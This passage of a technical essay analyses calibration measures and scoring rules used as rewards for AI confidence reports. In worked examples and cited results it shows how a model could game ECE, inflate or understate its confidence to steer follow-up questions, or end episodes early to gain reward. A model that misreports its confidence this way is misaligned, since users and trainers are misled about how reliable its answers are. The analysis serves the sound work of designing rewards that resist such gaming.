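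Take 30 questions, and suppose that seven of the ten coins land heads (outcome 1). The honest forecaster now has a group of ten reports of 0.5 of which seven came true. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the coins, but then reports 0.5 for four events in the second block that it knows will not happen:

| Report | Honest: number of reports | Honest: came true | Strategic: number of reports | Strategic: came true |
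|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The honest ECE is 10/30 × 0.2, or about 0.067, and the strategic ECE is 0. The Brier score reverses this ranking. The honest total is -2.5, and the strategic total is -3.5 because each of the four false reports lowers it by 0.25.

The repair always works. If there are too few heads, the forecaster reports 0.5 for some of the certain events in the third block. It could offset even ten heads in a row by reporting 0.5 for the ten zeros in the second block. The honest forecaster nearly always has some sampling error. Its expected ECE is about 0.23/sqrt(T), which is 0.04 for 30 questions and 0.004 for 3,000.

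That shrinks with T, but *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a version where it doesn't. Each coin has a slightly different bias between 1/4 and 3/4. Every honest report on a coin is then unique and forms a group of one, so the honest ECE is at least 1/12 however long the sequence is. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for every coin and repairs the record afterwards still gets an ECE of zero.

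Sorting reports into bins reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the problem arises even when no event has a certain outcome. Haghtalab and colleagues study the smooth calibration error, which treats nearby reports as almost the same instead of putting them in separate groups. They prove that for any sequence of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as sqrt(T), while another strategy keeps it to a power of log T. With fair coins, the strategic forecaster reports 0.5 for the first half of the flips. If more than half of those flips are heads, it then reports slightly more than 0.5 until the shortfall of heads relative to these reports cancels the earlier excess.

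### Truthful, complete and sound

Haghtalab and colleagues introduced truthfulness as a requirement for calibration measures. These measures are errors, so lower is better. A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes its expected error by reporting them. Two further conditions make sure that the measure says something about calibration:

- it is complete if the expected error of calibrated reports goes to zero as the sequence gets longer;
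- it is sound if the expected error of miscalibrated reports does not.

A measure that always equals zero is truthful and complete, but useless because it isn't sound. ECE is complete and sound but not truthful. The average Brier penalty is truthful and sound but not complete, because honest reports of 0.5 on fair coins get an average penalty of 0.25 no matter how many coins are flipped. Someone who sees only the 0.25 can't tell whether the forecaster was bad or the events were unpredictable.

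To get all three properties at least approximately, Haghtalab and colleagues modified the smooth calibration error. Their subsampled version selects each question with probability one half, computes the error on the selected questions, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster that can balance the whole record still can't balance every random selection from it. They prove that the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any strategy can reach, with the same constant for all sequences.

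In the run with seven heads, the smooth calibration error equals the ECE, 0.067 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With subsampling, the errors are 0.036 and 0.024, so the strategic forecaster still scores better. On long three-block sequences, its expected error is lower than the honest forecaster's by a factor of about √2, and this advantage does not shrink as the sequences get longer. A measure that is "truthful up to a constant" is much better than one that puts no limit on the ratio of honest to strategic error, but training on it would still reward misreporting.

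Qiao and Zhao (2025) also subsample in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* and reach a constant factor for independent outcomes. A low error on their measure also protects people who act on the forecasts from regretting it.

### When all reports come before the outcomes

Exact truthfulness is possible if the outcomes are independent and the forecaster submits every report before seeing any of them. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call this the batch setting. ECE is not truthful even in this setting. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, honest reports are all different, so their ECE is at least 1/3, while a forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE of order 1/sqrt(T).

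Their measure, the averaged two-bin error, splits the reports into those below a threshold and the rest. In each bin, it sums the differences between report and outcome and squares the sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by T^2, and averages the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

To see why this is truthful, take any bin. Its expected squared sum is

(sum of (q - p))^2 + sum of p(1 - p)

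where the second part is the variance of the outcomes in the bin. Variances of independent outcomes add up, so over both bins the second parts always total the sum of p(1 - p) over all questions, no matter how the reports fall into bins. The forecaster can influence only the first part, and honest reports make it zero. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's contribution by the number of reports in the bin, and that division is what makes it profitable to merge bins by reporting the same number everywhere.

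The argument fails when outcomes arrive one at a time. In the run with seven heads, the two-bin error is 4/900 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. The strategic forecaster bases its false reports in the second block on the coin flips in the first, so they can cancel an error that independent reports could only increase.

The problem of the previous section returns, even in the batch setting, when a model picks its own answer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that a truthful measure stops being truthful when applied to a forecaster's confidence in its top answer, because the forecaster can change which answer it puts on top. They fix this by adding the error rate divided by the number of questions, n. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability p of being right then contributes (1 - p^2)/n^2 to the expected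 error, instead of p(1 - p)/n^2. The p^2 term is the same as in RLCR with the sign reversed, so a better answer always lowers the expected error.

### Why no measure is exactly truthful in a sequence

Hartline and colleagues left open whether a measure could be exactly truthful, complete and sound when outcomes arrive one by one. Gokul and colleagues proved in 2026 that no measure can be all three, even if the outcomes are independent. They note that Pahan Dewasurendra separately reached related results, using a stricter definition of truthfulness that also covers correlated outcomes.

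The warm-up proof assumes that the measure ignores the order of the questions. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of n fair coins will land heads, then predicts n events that are certain to happen. The honest reports are 0.5 for each coin and 1 for each certain event. With probability 1/2^n, every coin lands tails. The honest record then has n reports of 0.5 for events that didn't happen and n reports of 1 for events that did, which looks badly miscalibrated. Now consider a forecaster who reports honestly unless every coin lands tails, in which case it keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events. Its record in that case has 2n reports of 0.5, and half of the events happened, so it looks perfectly calibrated. For large n, a complete and sound measure must give this record the lower error. Since the two forecasters' reports are otherwise identical, the dishonest one has the lower expected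 error.

With ten coins and ECE as the measure, the rare case has probability 1/1,024. In that case, honest reporting gives an error of 0.25 and dishonest reporting gives an error of 0, so the expected gain from dishonesty is about 0.00024.

To cover measures that depend on the order, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of generating a record of T fair coin flips. In the calibrated record, every report is 0.5. In the miscalibrated record, the report is 0.5 when the outcome is 0 and 1 when the outcome is 1. They turn the first record into the second by changing one position at a time. The expected error must rise overall, so it must rise in at least one step. The records before and after that step differ only if the outcome at the changed position is 1, in which case the report changes from 0.5 to 1. So there is some history after which reporting 0.5 for an event that is certain to happen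 gives a lower expected error than reporting 1. The proof ends by constructing a sequence of independent questions in which this history can occur.

The proof also gives a minimum size for the gain. Let D be the difference in expected error between the miscalibrated and the calibrated record. Some forecaster can then gain at least

4D / (T × 2^T)

by misreporting. For 20 questions this is about two ten-millionths of D. The factor is so small because the forecaster has to wait for one particular history. This is only what the theorem guarantees for every measure, and a badly chosen measure can lose much more, as ECE does on the three blocks.

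### A repair with a small squared penalty

Since the unavoidable gain is so small, Gokul and colleagues look for a measure that comes close to it. They start from the smooth calibration error and change it in two steps.

One version of the score subtracts a tolerance, such as T^(-1/4), from the measured error and counts any negative result as zero. An honest forecaster's sampling error almost always stays within the tolerance on long sequences, so its expected error is almost zero and no strategy can do much better. The weakness of this version is that a strategic forecaster's expected error can still be many times smaller than an honest forecaster's, even when both are tiny.

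They then add the average Brier penalty, multiplied by a small weight that also shrinks like T^(-1/4). Whatever the forecaster does, it cannot avoid the part of this penalty that comes from the unpredictability of the events. That puts a floor under every strategy's error. Measured against this floor, the advantage of misreporting is negligible, and for long sequences the honest error exceeds the best possible one by a factor of at most

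1 + exp(-sqrt(T)/64)

The measure stays complete because the weight on the Brier penalty goes to zero, and it stays sound because the tolerance also goes to zero. Other choices of tolerance make the factor approach 1 faster.

### What to use as a reward

The sum of proper scores is the safer choice for training on a fixed sequence of questions. It is exactly truthful for any number of questions, even when their outcomes are correlated. It is incomplete, which is a drawback for measuring a model's calibration but does no harm in a reward, because the part of the score that reflects unpredictable events is the same whatever the model reports.

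Proper scores also reward information more strongly. In the earlier example, a model has success rates of 90% on 50 easy tasks and 30% on 50 hard ones. If the outcomes are independent, the averaged two-bin error has the same expected value, 0.0015, whether the model reports 0.9 and 0.3 or reports 0.6 throughout. Truthfulness guarantees only that the informed reports do no worse in expectation, whereas under the Brier score they do better, with -0.15 compared to -0.24.

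ECE is still useful for checking a trained model, preferably on questions that weren't used in the reward, but even then it can mislead. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relationship between ordinary calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. Their truthful measures gave similar results with both bin counts. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a constraint that keeps a model's ECE on a held-out set of factual questions from rising more than a set amount above its starting value. This is less risky than rewarding every reduction in ECE, but a model could still satisfy the constraint by reporting its average success rate as its confidence on every question.

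Exact truthfulness may not be necessary in practice. Reinforcement learning uses a limited number of samples, so it is unlikely to discover a trick that raises the score in only one of 2^T sequences. The repair strategy on the three blocks also requires feedback on whether earlier answers were right, which a chatbot often never receives. Gokul and colleagues' measure is therefore a reasonable way to evaluate long series of forecasts.

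As a reward for conversations, though, it offers little beyond the Brier score. With 40 questions, T^(-1/4) is about 0.40, so smooth calibration errors below 0.40 wouldn't affect the measure. For most models, only the Brier penalty would remain, multiplied by 0.40.

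## Reporting again and again on the same question

An agent fixing a bug may state at every turn how likely the tests are to pass at the end. All of these reports concern the same claim, so one outcome settles them all. We first assume that the reports affect neither the outcome nor the evidence the agent sees along the way.

### Honest beliefs have no predictable direction

Take an agent that gives its fix a 0.5 chance of working and is about to run a check. The check will move this belief to 0.9 or to 0.1. The two results must then be equally likely. If the good result had a probability of 0.7, the average belief after the check would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the agent should believe 0.66 already. In general, if p_t is the honest belief at turn t,

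E[p_(t+1), given everything seen by turn t] = p_t

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Honest beliefs have it because the chance of success now is an average of the chances after each possible next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is.

The property fixes only the average of the next belief, so a series of honest reports can still drift in one direction for a long time. Suppose an agent has five attempts at a task, each with a 25% chance of success. Its honest probability of succeeding starts at 0.76. If every attempt fails, it falls to 0.68, 0.58, 0.44, 0.25 and finally 0. Before each attempt, a fall is three times as likely as a rise, but a rise would take the probability to 1, so the expected change is zero. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that this pattern is typical of questions about whether something will happen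 by a certain date. A steady decline in one agent's log is therefore no sign of a fault, and a fair test has to average over many episodes.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built such a test. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty by p(1 - p). For a martingale, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Their example is someone who watches two fair coin flips and tracks the probability of two heads:

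| Flips | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. Since p(1 - p) is also the Brier penalty that an honest reporter expects, movement should on average come with an equal improvement in the expected Brier score. A model whose confidence swings widely without settling closer to 0 or 1 is reacting to noise. If it starts at 0.5 and then swings between 0.3 and 0.7, about seventeen full swings are enough to reject honest updating at the 5% level.

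People fail this test too. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who tracked nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. On a large sports betting exchange, the movement in prices nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty.

Language models seem to err in the other direction, at least while they reason. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning, then regressed the change in belief on the belief before it. For a martingale, the slope is zero. With step-by-step reasoning, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online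 debating forum. At a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 moves up by 0.08 more per step, on average, than a belief of 0.1.

Overly cautious early statements would also produce a positive slope, but then the later updates would bring the model closer to the truth. However, He and colleagues, who tested six models from 2024 and 2025, found worse Brier scores on forecasting questions where the slope was further from zero. This suggests that the models were becoming more confident in their first opinion without good reason. The slope also misses some violations. If every belief rose by 0.05 at each step, the increase would appear in the regression's constant term and the slope would be zero.

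Repeating a question can shift a model's answer probabilities even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and read each option's probability directly from the model. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the model against drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. The study measured the probability of giving each answer rather than stated confidence, but a trainer who asks for confidence at every turn has reason to check for the same effect.

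None of these tests require knowing the outcomes, which makes them easier to run but limits what they can detect. For example, a model that reports 0.9 at every turn but succeeds half the time never moves predictably from one report to the next, so its overconfidence can be detected only from the outcomes. A violation shows that the reports are not honest, correctly updated beliefs, but not whether the model updates badly or its training rewards misreporting.

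### Paying for the last report or for each improvement

If the number of turns is fixed, adding up the Brier scores keeps every report honest, for the same reason as with different questions.

If a trainer scores only the last report because it is the one the user acts on, that report will be honest, but the earlier ones won't affect the model's score. The model could report 0.5 or random numbers until the final turn without penalty.

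Another idea comes from prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market scoring rule, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe as a contract offered to one forecaster after another. Whoever replaces the current report receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Writing S(q, y) for the score of report q when the outcome is y, the payment at turn t is

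S(q_t, y) - S(q_(t-1), y)

With many forecasters, this pays each of them for what they add and avoids paying twice for the same information. With a single reporter, the payments telescope. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the total is

S(q_T, y) - S(q_0, y)

The rule again gives the model no incentive to report honestly at intermediate steps. If the designer fixes the starting point q_0, the rule amounts to scoring only the last report. If the model chooses q_0 and receives no score for it, the rule is worse, because the model gains by making its first report inaccurate. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 throughout. Reporting 0.8 every time earns a total of 0. If it reports 0 first and then 0.8, its expected total is -0.16 - (-0.8) = 0.64.

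The payments no longer telescope if someone else, such as a user adding information, changes the current forecast between reports. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, study an expert who makes repeated predictions to a market and earns the change in score each time. A proper score guarantees honesty only for the expert's last prediction. In one of their examples, the expert and the market each receive signals that are off by the same amount, some too high and some too low, so anyone who has seen one of each can average them to get the exact answer. An honest first prediction gives the market a 50% chance of working out the answer before the expert can get credit for it. By hiding the first signal, the expert keeps a 75% chance of announcing the answer first.

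In their main model, by contrast, Ban and colleagues prove that the expert does best by reporting truthfully whenever a new signal arrives. This model assumes that the public forecast improves through small random steps and that the expert foresees a fixed share of each one. Whether a sequence of differences rewards honesty therefore depends on how the expert's information combines with what others learn. The same factor determines when several traders bluff one another.

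For a single reporter, discounting repairs the rule. Let the model collect the score of its first report, and multiply each later difference by another factor g between 0 and 1:

S(q_0, y) + g[S(q_1, y) - S(q_0, y)] + ... + g^T[S(q_T, y) - S(q_(T-1), y)]

The score of an intermediate report q_t now has weight g^t from its own turn and -g^(t+1) from the next, for a net weight of g^t(1 - g). The last report has weight g^T. The total is therefore a positively weighted sum of proper scores, and honest reporting is strictly optimal at every turn. With g = 0.9 and four reports, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729. Earlier improvements earn more reward, so the model earns less if it holds back what it knows.

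The incentive for accurate intermediate reports is weak when g is close to 1. In this example, a second report that is off by 0.2 lowers the expected total by only 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036. A smaller g strengthens the incentive for the early reports but weakens it for the last one.

### When the number of turns varies

Most agents decide for themselves when to stop. Return to the agent whose belief of 0.5 would move to 0.9 or 0.1 after a check. It can report 0.5 and stop, or report 0.5, run the check and report again. It could also spend an extra turn that tells it nothing. The table gives the expected reward if it reports honestly:

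| Way to pay | Stop at 0.5 | Check, then report again | Waste a turn, report 0.5 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Brier score only | -0.25 | -0.09 | -0.25 |
| Sum of Brier scores | -0.25 | -0.34 | -0.50 |
| Same, with 1 added to each score | 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| Average of Brier scores | -0.25 | -0.17 | -0.25 |
| Discounted differences, g = 0.9 | -0.25 | -0.106 | -0.25 |

Summing the scores discourages the check, even though the check makes the final report much better, because each additional report adds a penalty. Adding 1 to each score doesn't affect incentives when the number of turns is fixed, but when the number can vary, a wasted turn then raises the expected total by a lot. No other constant solves the problem, because with c added to each score, a wasted turn at belief p changes the expected total by c - p(1 - p), which cannot be zero for every p.

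The average favours checking, but it also rewards padding with repeated reports. If the agent repeats its report of 0.9 or 0.1 after the check, the average rises from -0.17 to -0.143, and further repeats bring it closer to -0.09. Scoring only the last report avoids this, and so do the discounted differences, because a repeated report leaves the score unchanged. When only the last report counts, the check raises the expected score by 0.16, which equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

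Users often decide when to stop based on the agent's reported confidence. Suppose the user accepts the result once the reported confidence reaches 0.75 and otherwise asks for a check. Under the sum of Brier scores, an agent that honestly reports 0.5 gets checked and has an expected total of -0.34. If it falsely reports 0.75, the episode ends with an expected score of -0.25 - 0.25^2 = -0.3125. The false report scores better overall because it lowers the first expected score by 0.0625 but avoids a second expected score of -0.09.

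The other rules do not reward this exaggeration, but they can reward understatement. Suppose the agent believes 0.8 and a check would settle the question. If it honestly reports 0.8, the episode ends with an expected score of -0.16. If it reports 0.74 instead, it gets the check and can then report 1 or 0 with certainty. Its expected reward becomes 0 if only the last report counts, -0.016 with discounted differences and -0.082 with the average. The honest report scores higher here only under the plain sum, by less than 0.004. None of these rules is incentive compatible in general once the report decides whether the episode continues, which is a simple form of steering.

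### When the outcome decides the weight

Episode length can distort the reports even when the model has no control over it. Many tasks end as soon as they succeed, so short episodes are mostly successes. Any rule that gives reports more weight in short episodes therefore also gives them more weight when the claim turns out to be true.

Let the weight be w1 if the claim is true and w0 if it is false. With belief p, a report of q expects a Brier score of

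-w1 p(1 - q)^2 - w0(1 - p)q^2

Setting the derivative to zero gives w1 p(1 - q) = w0(1 - p)q, so the best report is

q = w1 p / (w1 p + w0(1 - p))

The weights multiply the odds, p/(1 - p), by w1/w0. The GRPO distortion and Hathidara's balanced reward are both instances of this formula. More generally, for every proper score and for forecasts of any quantity, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved this in 2011, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) presents the result.

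"Forecaster's Dilemma", the title of a paper by Lerch and colleagues, refers to the habit of judging forecasters only after disasters, which gives ordinary outcomes zero weight. Their simulation compared a forecaster who had the best possible information with one who added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all cases, the second forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

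Forecasting websites ran into a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a question stays open for up to ten weeks and asks whether a minister will resign. The minister will resign in the first week, with probability 0.2, or not at all. The site averages each forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was open. If the minister resigns, the question closes at once and the first week makes up the whole average. If not, the first week is a tenth of the average, and the forecaster can safely report 0 for the other nine weeks. The first week's score therefore has weight 1 if the minister resigns and 0.1 if not, and the formula gives a best first-week report of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. This false report has an expected average score of -0.057, compared with -0.131 for an honest 0.2.

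Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that Good Judgment Open, a large public forecasting site, used a score of this kind. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The best report is 74%. The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 instead of 0.01.) They also show a real question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately. People who happen to forecast this way rise in the rankings, and others learn from their scores.

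Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had reported the problem to IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the original forecasting tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper score.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, avoids the problem by averaging scores over the time the question was scheduled to be open, counting any days left after an early resolution as zeros. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by predicting close to 100% at first, when the question can only resolve as yes, and lowering their forecasts later. Each day is in effect a separate question, and its weight has to be the same as the others' or at least settled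 in advance. As a result, people who correctly predicted an early event get a small score.

In the minister example, this rule gives the first week a weight of 0.1 whatever happens. The expected score is then -0.016 for an honest report of 0.2 and -0.042 for the false report of 0.71.

The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose successful episodes always take five turns, failed ones run to a limit of twenty, and the reward is the average Brier score over the episode. An agent that believes it has a 0.3 chance of success gets the best expected reward by reporting 0.63 in each of the first five turns. If failed episodes instead end after five turns, for example because a mistake cannot be undone, and successful ones take twenty, the best report is 0.10.

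Hathidara's household tasks suggest how large the effect could be. The base rate fell from 20% in the first three steps to 5.7% over all steps, which implies that failed episodes were about four times as long as successful ones. Averaging the score within each episode would have made roughly 0.5 the best-scoring report when the honest one was 0.2.

Discounted differences have this flaw too. If the task succeeds right after a report at turn t, that report is the last one and has weight g^t. If the task goes on, the report has weight g^t(1 - g). With g = 0.9, the first weight is again ten times the second, so an agent with a 0.2 chance of immediate success, and no chance afterwards, would do best to report 0.71.

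The Metaculus rule also works for agents and handles both problems. The designer fixes a schedule of, say, ten turns. A report counts on every turn until the agent replaces it or the outcome is known, even if the agent has stopped. Turns after the outcome is known score zero. Dividing the total by ten gives every turn the same weight, whatever the outcome. The agent gains nothing by wasting turns, and the agent with the useful check has an expected score of -0.106 if it runs the check and -0.25 if it doesn't. The agent still has a reason to misreport if the user stops at a certain confidence, and an agent that can make its own task fail at once can do so to score zero on the remaining turns.

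A designer may reasonably care more about some errors than others, such as an agent's overconfidence just before a failure. Weighting the score by outcome is the wrong way to account for this. Lerch and colleagues instead recommend scores that weight thresholds, as in the family of exams with different penalties for wrong answers, and these scores remain proper.

### Paying for the search for information

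A check usually uses resources such as time or computing power. If the trainer scores only the last report and subtracts 0.2 for the check, the agent will skip it, because checking improves the expected score by only 0.16. Doubling the Brier score would make the check worthwhile. But a model that also earns a fixed reward for right answers may then give up on hard questions, as happened with Brier-2. Economists therefore ask which scoring rule gives the strongest incentive to gather information when the size of the rewards is limited.

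In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) express the value of a check as the average honest expected score G over the beliefs the check might lead to, minus G at the present belief. If the designer knows the agent's belief before the check, the best G is V-shaped, with its lowest point at that belief. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, note that the same shape is best when each payment must stay within fixed limits.

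For a starting belief of 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the V-shaped rule gives 1 if the report was on the right side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The check that moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. This gain of 0.4 gives the agent a strong reason to check, and it is two and a half times the gain under the Brier score, which also spans a range of 1. But the rule gives the same reward for a report of 0.6 as for 0.9, so it is proper without being strictly proper, and the agent has no reason to report more than which side of 0.5 its belief is on.

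It also stops working after one step. Suppose the first check brings the belief to 0.9 and a second would move it to either 0.99 or 0.6. Both values are on the same side of the V, where G is a straight line, so the second check is worth nothing. Under the Brier score, it is worth 0.027.

Rules for agents that can keep making observations are therefore smoother. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, consider an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. They derive an index that ranks proper scores by how strongly they reward precision. Chen and Yu instead judge a rule by the smallest gain the agent might get from one more observation, compared with what the best rule could offer. By this standard, the quadratic score is optimal when each new observation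 changes the belief only slightly, and the logarithmic score is optimal when the agent learns about a coin's bias flip by flip. The logarithmic score can qualify despite its unlimited penalties because Chen and Yu limit only the expected payment.

All of these rules pay for one final report. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) asks whether a designer can get more effort from a forecaster by also collecting reports along the way and making payments depend on their timing. Each period, the forecaster privately searches for evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. Finding nothing also gradually moves the forecaster's belief in one direction. The payments that best sustain effort at one belief can weaken it at another, so it seems natural to adjust them as the belief changes.

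A single final report under a fixed scoring rule gets as much work out of the agent as any other scheme if finding nothing leaves the agent's belief unchanged, if a discovery reveals the outcome for certain, or if every discovery moves the belief in the same direction. This applies to an agent searching its code for a bug that would certainly make the tests fail. Reports over time can help when discoveries are inconclusive and may point either way, as when a coding agent finds some encouraging signs and some worrying ones.

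Even then, payments must not rise over time for a forecaster that keeps reporting it has found nothing. Li and Libgober show that rising payments would let the forecaster stop working and lie about when it found something. The search must also last more than two periods, because with only two, asking for reports along the way never gets more work from the forecaster than asking for a single final report.

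## When the report changes which questions come next

A model can change which reports get scored by overstating its confidence to end a conversation, or by influencing the next question without changing the number of turns. A user who reads "confidence: 70%" might move on to a simple follow-up, but if the model reports "60%", the same user might press it on the point it finds hardest. The report affects which follow-up the model gets, but not the right answer to either one. Misreporting to change which questions come later is called steering.

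### When a false report pays

Let p be the model's belief and q its report. Let V(q) be the expected total score from all later turns after a report of q, and let d be the discount, a factor between 0 and 1 by which the trainer multiplies later rewards. Under the Brier score, the expected total is

-p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2 + d V(q)

The first term is the same for every report. Misreporting therefore pays exactly when some q satisfies

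d [V(q) - V(p)] > (q - p)^2

The right-hand side is the usual penalty for a misreport. The left-hand side depends on how users respond to confidence, which the scoring rule doesn't control.

Suppose a conversation has two turns and no discounting (d = 1), and the model gives its first answer a 0.6 chance of being right. If it reports 0.7, the user asks an easy follow-up that the model will answer correctly with probability 0.99. If it reports 0.6, the user asks a hard one that it will answer correctly with probability 0.5. In both cases, the model reports its confidence honestly on the second turn, because there is no later question to influence.

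| | Honest first report (0.6) | False first report (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, first turn | -0.24 | -0.25 |
| Brier score, second turn | -0.25 | -0.01 |
| Total | -0.49 | -0.26 |
| Total with correctness reward | 0.61 | 1.33 |

The model loses 0.01 by lying and gains 0.24. Adding a correctness reward of 1 per right answer raises the gain to 0.73, because an honest model's expected reward on the follow-up is then p^2, which is 0.98 for the easy question and 0.25 for the hard one. The correctness reward prevents a model from giving up on hard questions, but it triples the gain from avoiding them.

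The correctness reward also changes which questions are worth reaching. Under the Brier score alone, questions the model will almost certainly get wrong are as attractive as those it will almost certainly get right, but adding the correctness reward makes only the second kind attractive.

The incentive to steer which questions come next can lower a model's reported confidence as well as raise it. If users respond to doubt by asking something simpler, the model gains by understating its confidence.

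### How much influence honesty can survive

Real users are less predictable than this one. Suppose the false report raises the chance of the easy follow-up by only s, instead of from 0 to 1. The gain shrinks in proportion to d × s, while the cost stays at 0.01:

| d × s | Gain, Brier score | Gain with correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.730 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| 0.04 | 0.0096 | 0.029 |
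| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0073 |

Honest reporting still earns the most reward when the gain is below 0.01. For this, d × s must be below about 0.042 with the Brier score and below 0.014 with the correctness reward. An ordinary discount such as 0.9 barely reduces the incentive to misreport. A discount of zero removes it, which is the idea behind per-turn credit.

Longer conversations strengthen the incentive to misreport, because a false report lowers the model's score once but can raise it on many later questions. If one report replaces ten hard follow-ups with ten easy ones, the gain under the Brier score is 1.41 even with a discount factor of 0.9, which exceeds the maximum loss of 1 from any single misreport.

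These numbers assume that the user reacts to a cutoff at 0.7. If the user's behaviour instead changes smoothly, so that the chance of the easy follow-up equals the reported confidence, each extra 0.01 of confidence adds 0.0024 to the expected later score. The best report is then p + 0.12, or 0.72 for a belief of 0.6. With the correctness reward, it is about 0.97. If the influence is a tenth as strong, these two reports fall to 0.61 and 0.64. The distortion is therefore small when the influence is weak, but the honest report is never exactly optimal.

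In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study the general version of this conflict. Their agent earns a proper score for its report and a separate prize if the report gets an action approved. It misreports when the prize exceeds the score it would lose by misreporting.

If the chance of approval is a straight-line function of the report, the principal can still recover the agent's belief from the report. In the smooth example, someone who knows that every report is 0.12 too high can subtract 0.12, except for reports that have reached the upper limit of 1. But a principal usually wants to approve the good cases and reject the rest, which a straight line can't do. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the principal's best approval rule is never a straight line. Choosing that rule gives the agent a reason to misreport.

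The proposed remedy is to raise the cutoff instead of trying to restore honesty. Suppose a user wants to move on only when the model's belief is at least 0.7, and moving on is worth 0.04 to the model. The model can then exaggerate by up to 0.2 before the penalty exceeds the gain, so the user should set the cutoff at 0.9. Models with beliefs from 0.7 to 0.9 will report 0.9, and those with lower beliefs will not, because the penalty would be larger than the gain. The user therefore makes the same decisions as with honest reports and a cutoff of 0.7.

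The reports remain miscalibrated, with a cluster at 0.9 and none between 0.7 and 0.9. The user also has to know the size of the prize, which can't exceed 0.09 here, since that is the expected score a model gives up by reporting 1 when its belief is 0.7. In the two-turn example the prize is 0.24. With a cutoff of 0.7, every model with a belief above 0.21 would report at least 0.7, and with a cutoff of 1, every model with a belief above 0.51 would report 1.

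### Advice scored only on the option taken

Economists encountered the same problem in a different setting. A principal asks an expert to predict the result of each option, then takes the one that looks best. The principal can score only the prediction for that option, because the others are never tried.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. A prediction market, which pays for improving on the previous forecast, puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind is sure to fail, the company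 chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse option, and the expert earns an expected 1/9 under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast.

In the two-turn conversation, the model incurs a penalty of (q - p)^2 for its false report. Here it incurs no penalty, because the false prediction concerns an option that the company then doesn't take, so nobody ever scores it. Any gain at all therefore makes the lie worthwhile.

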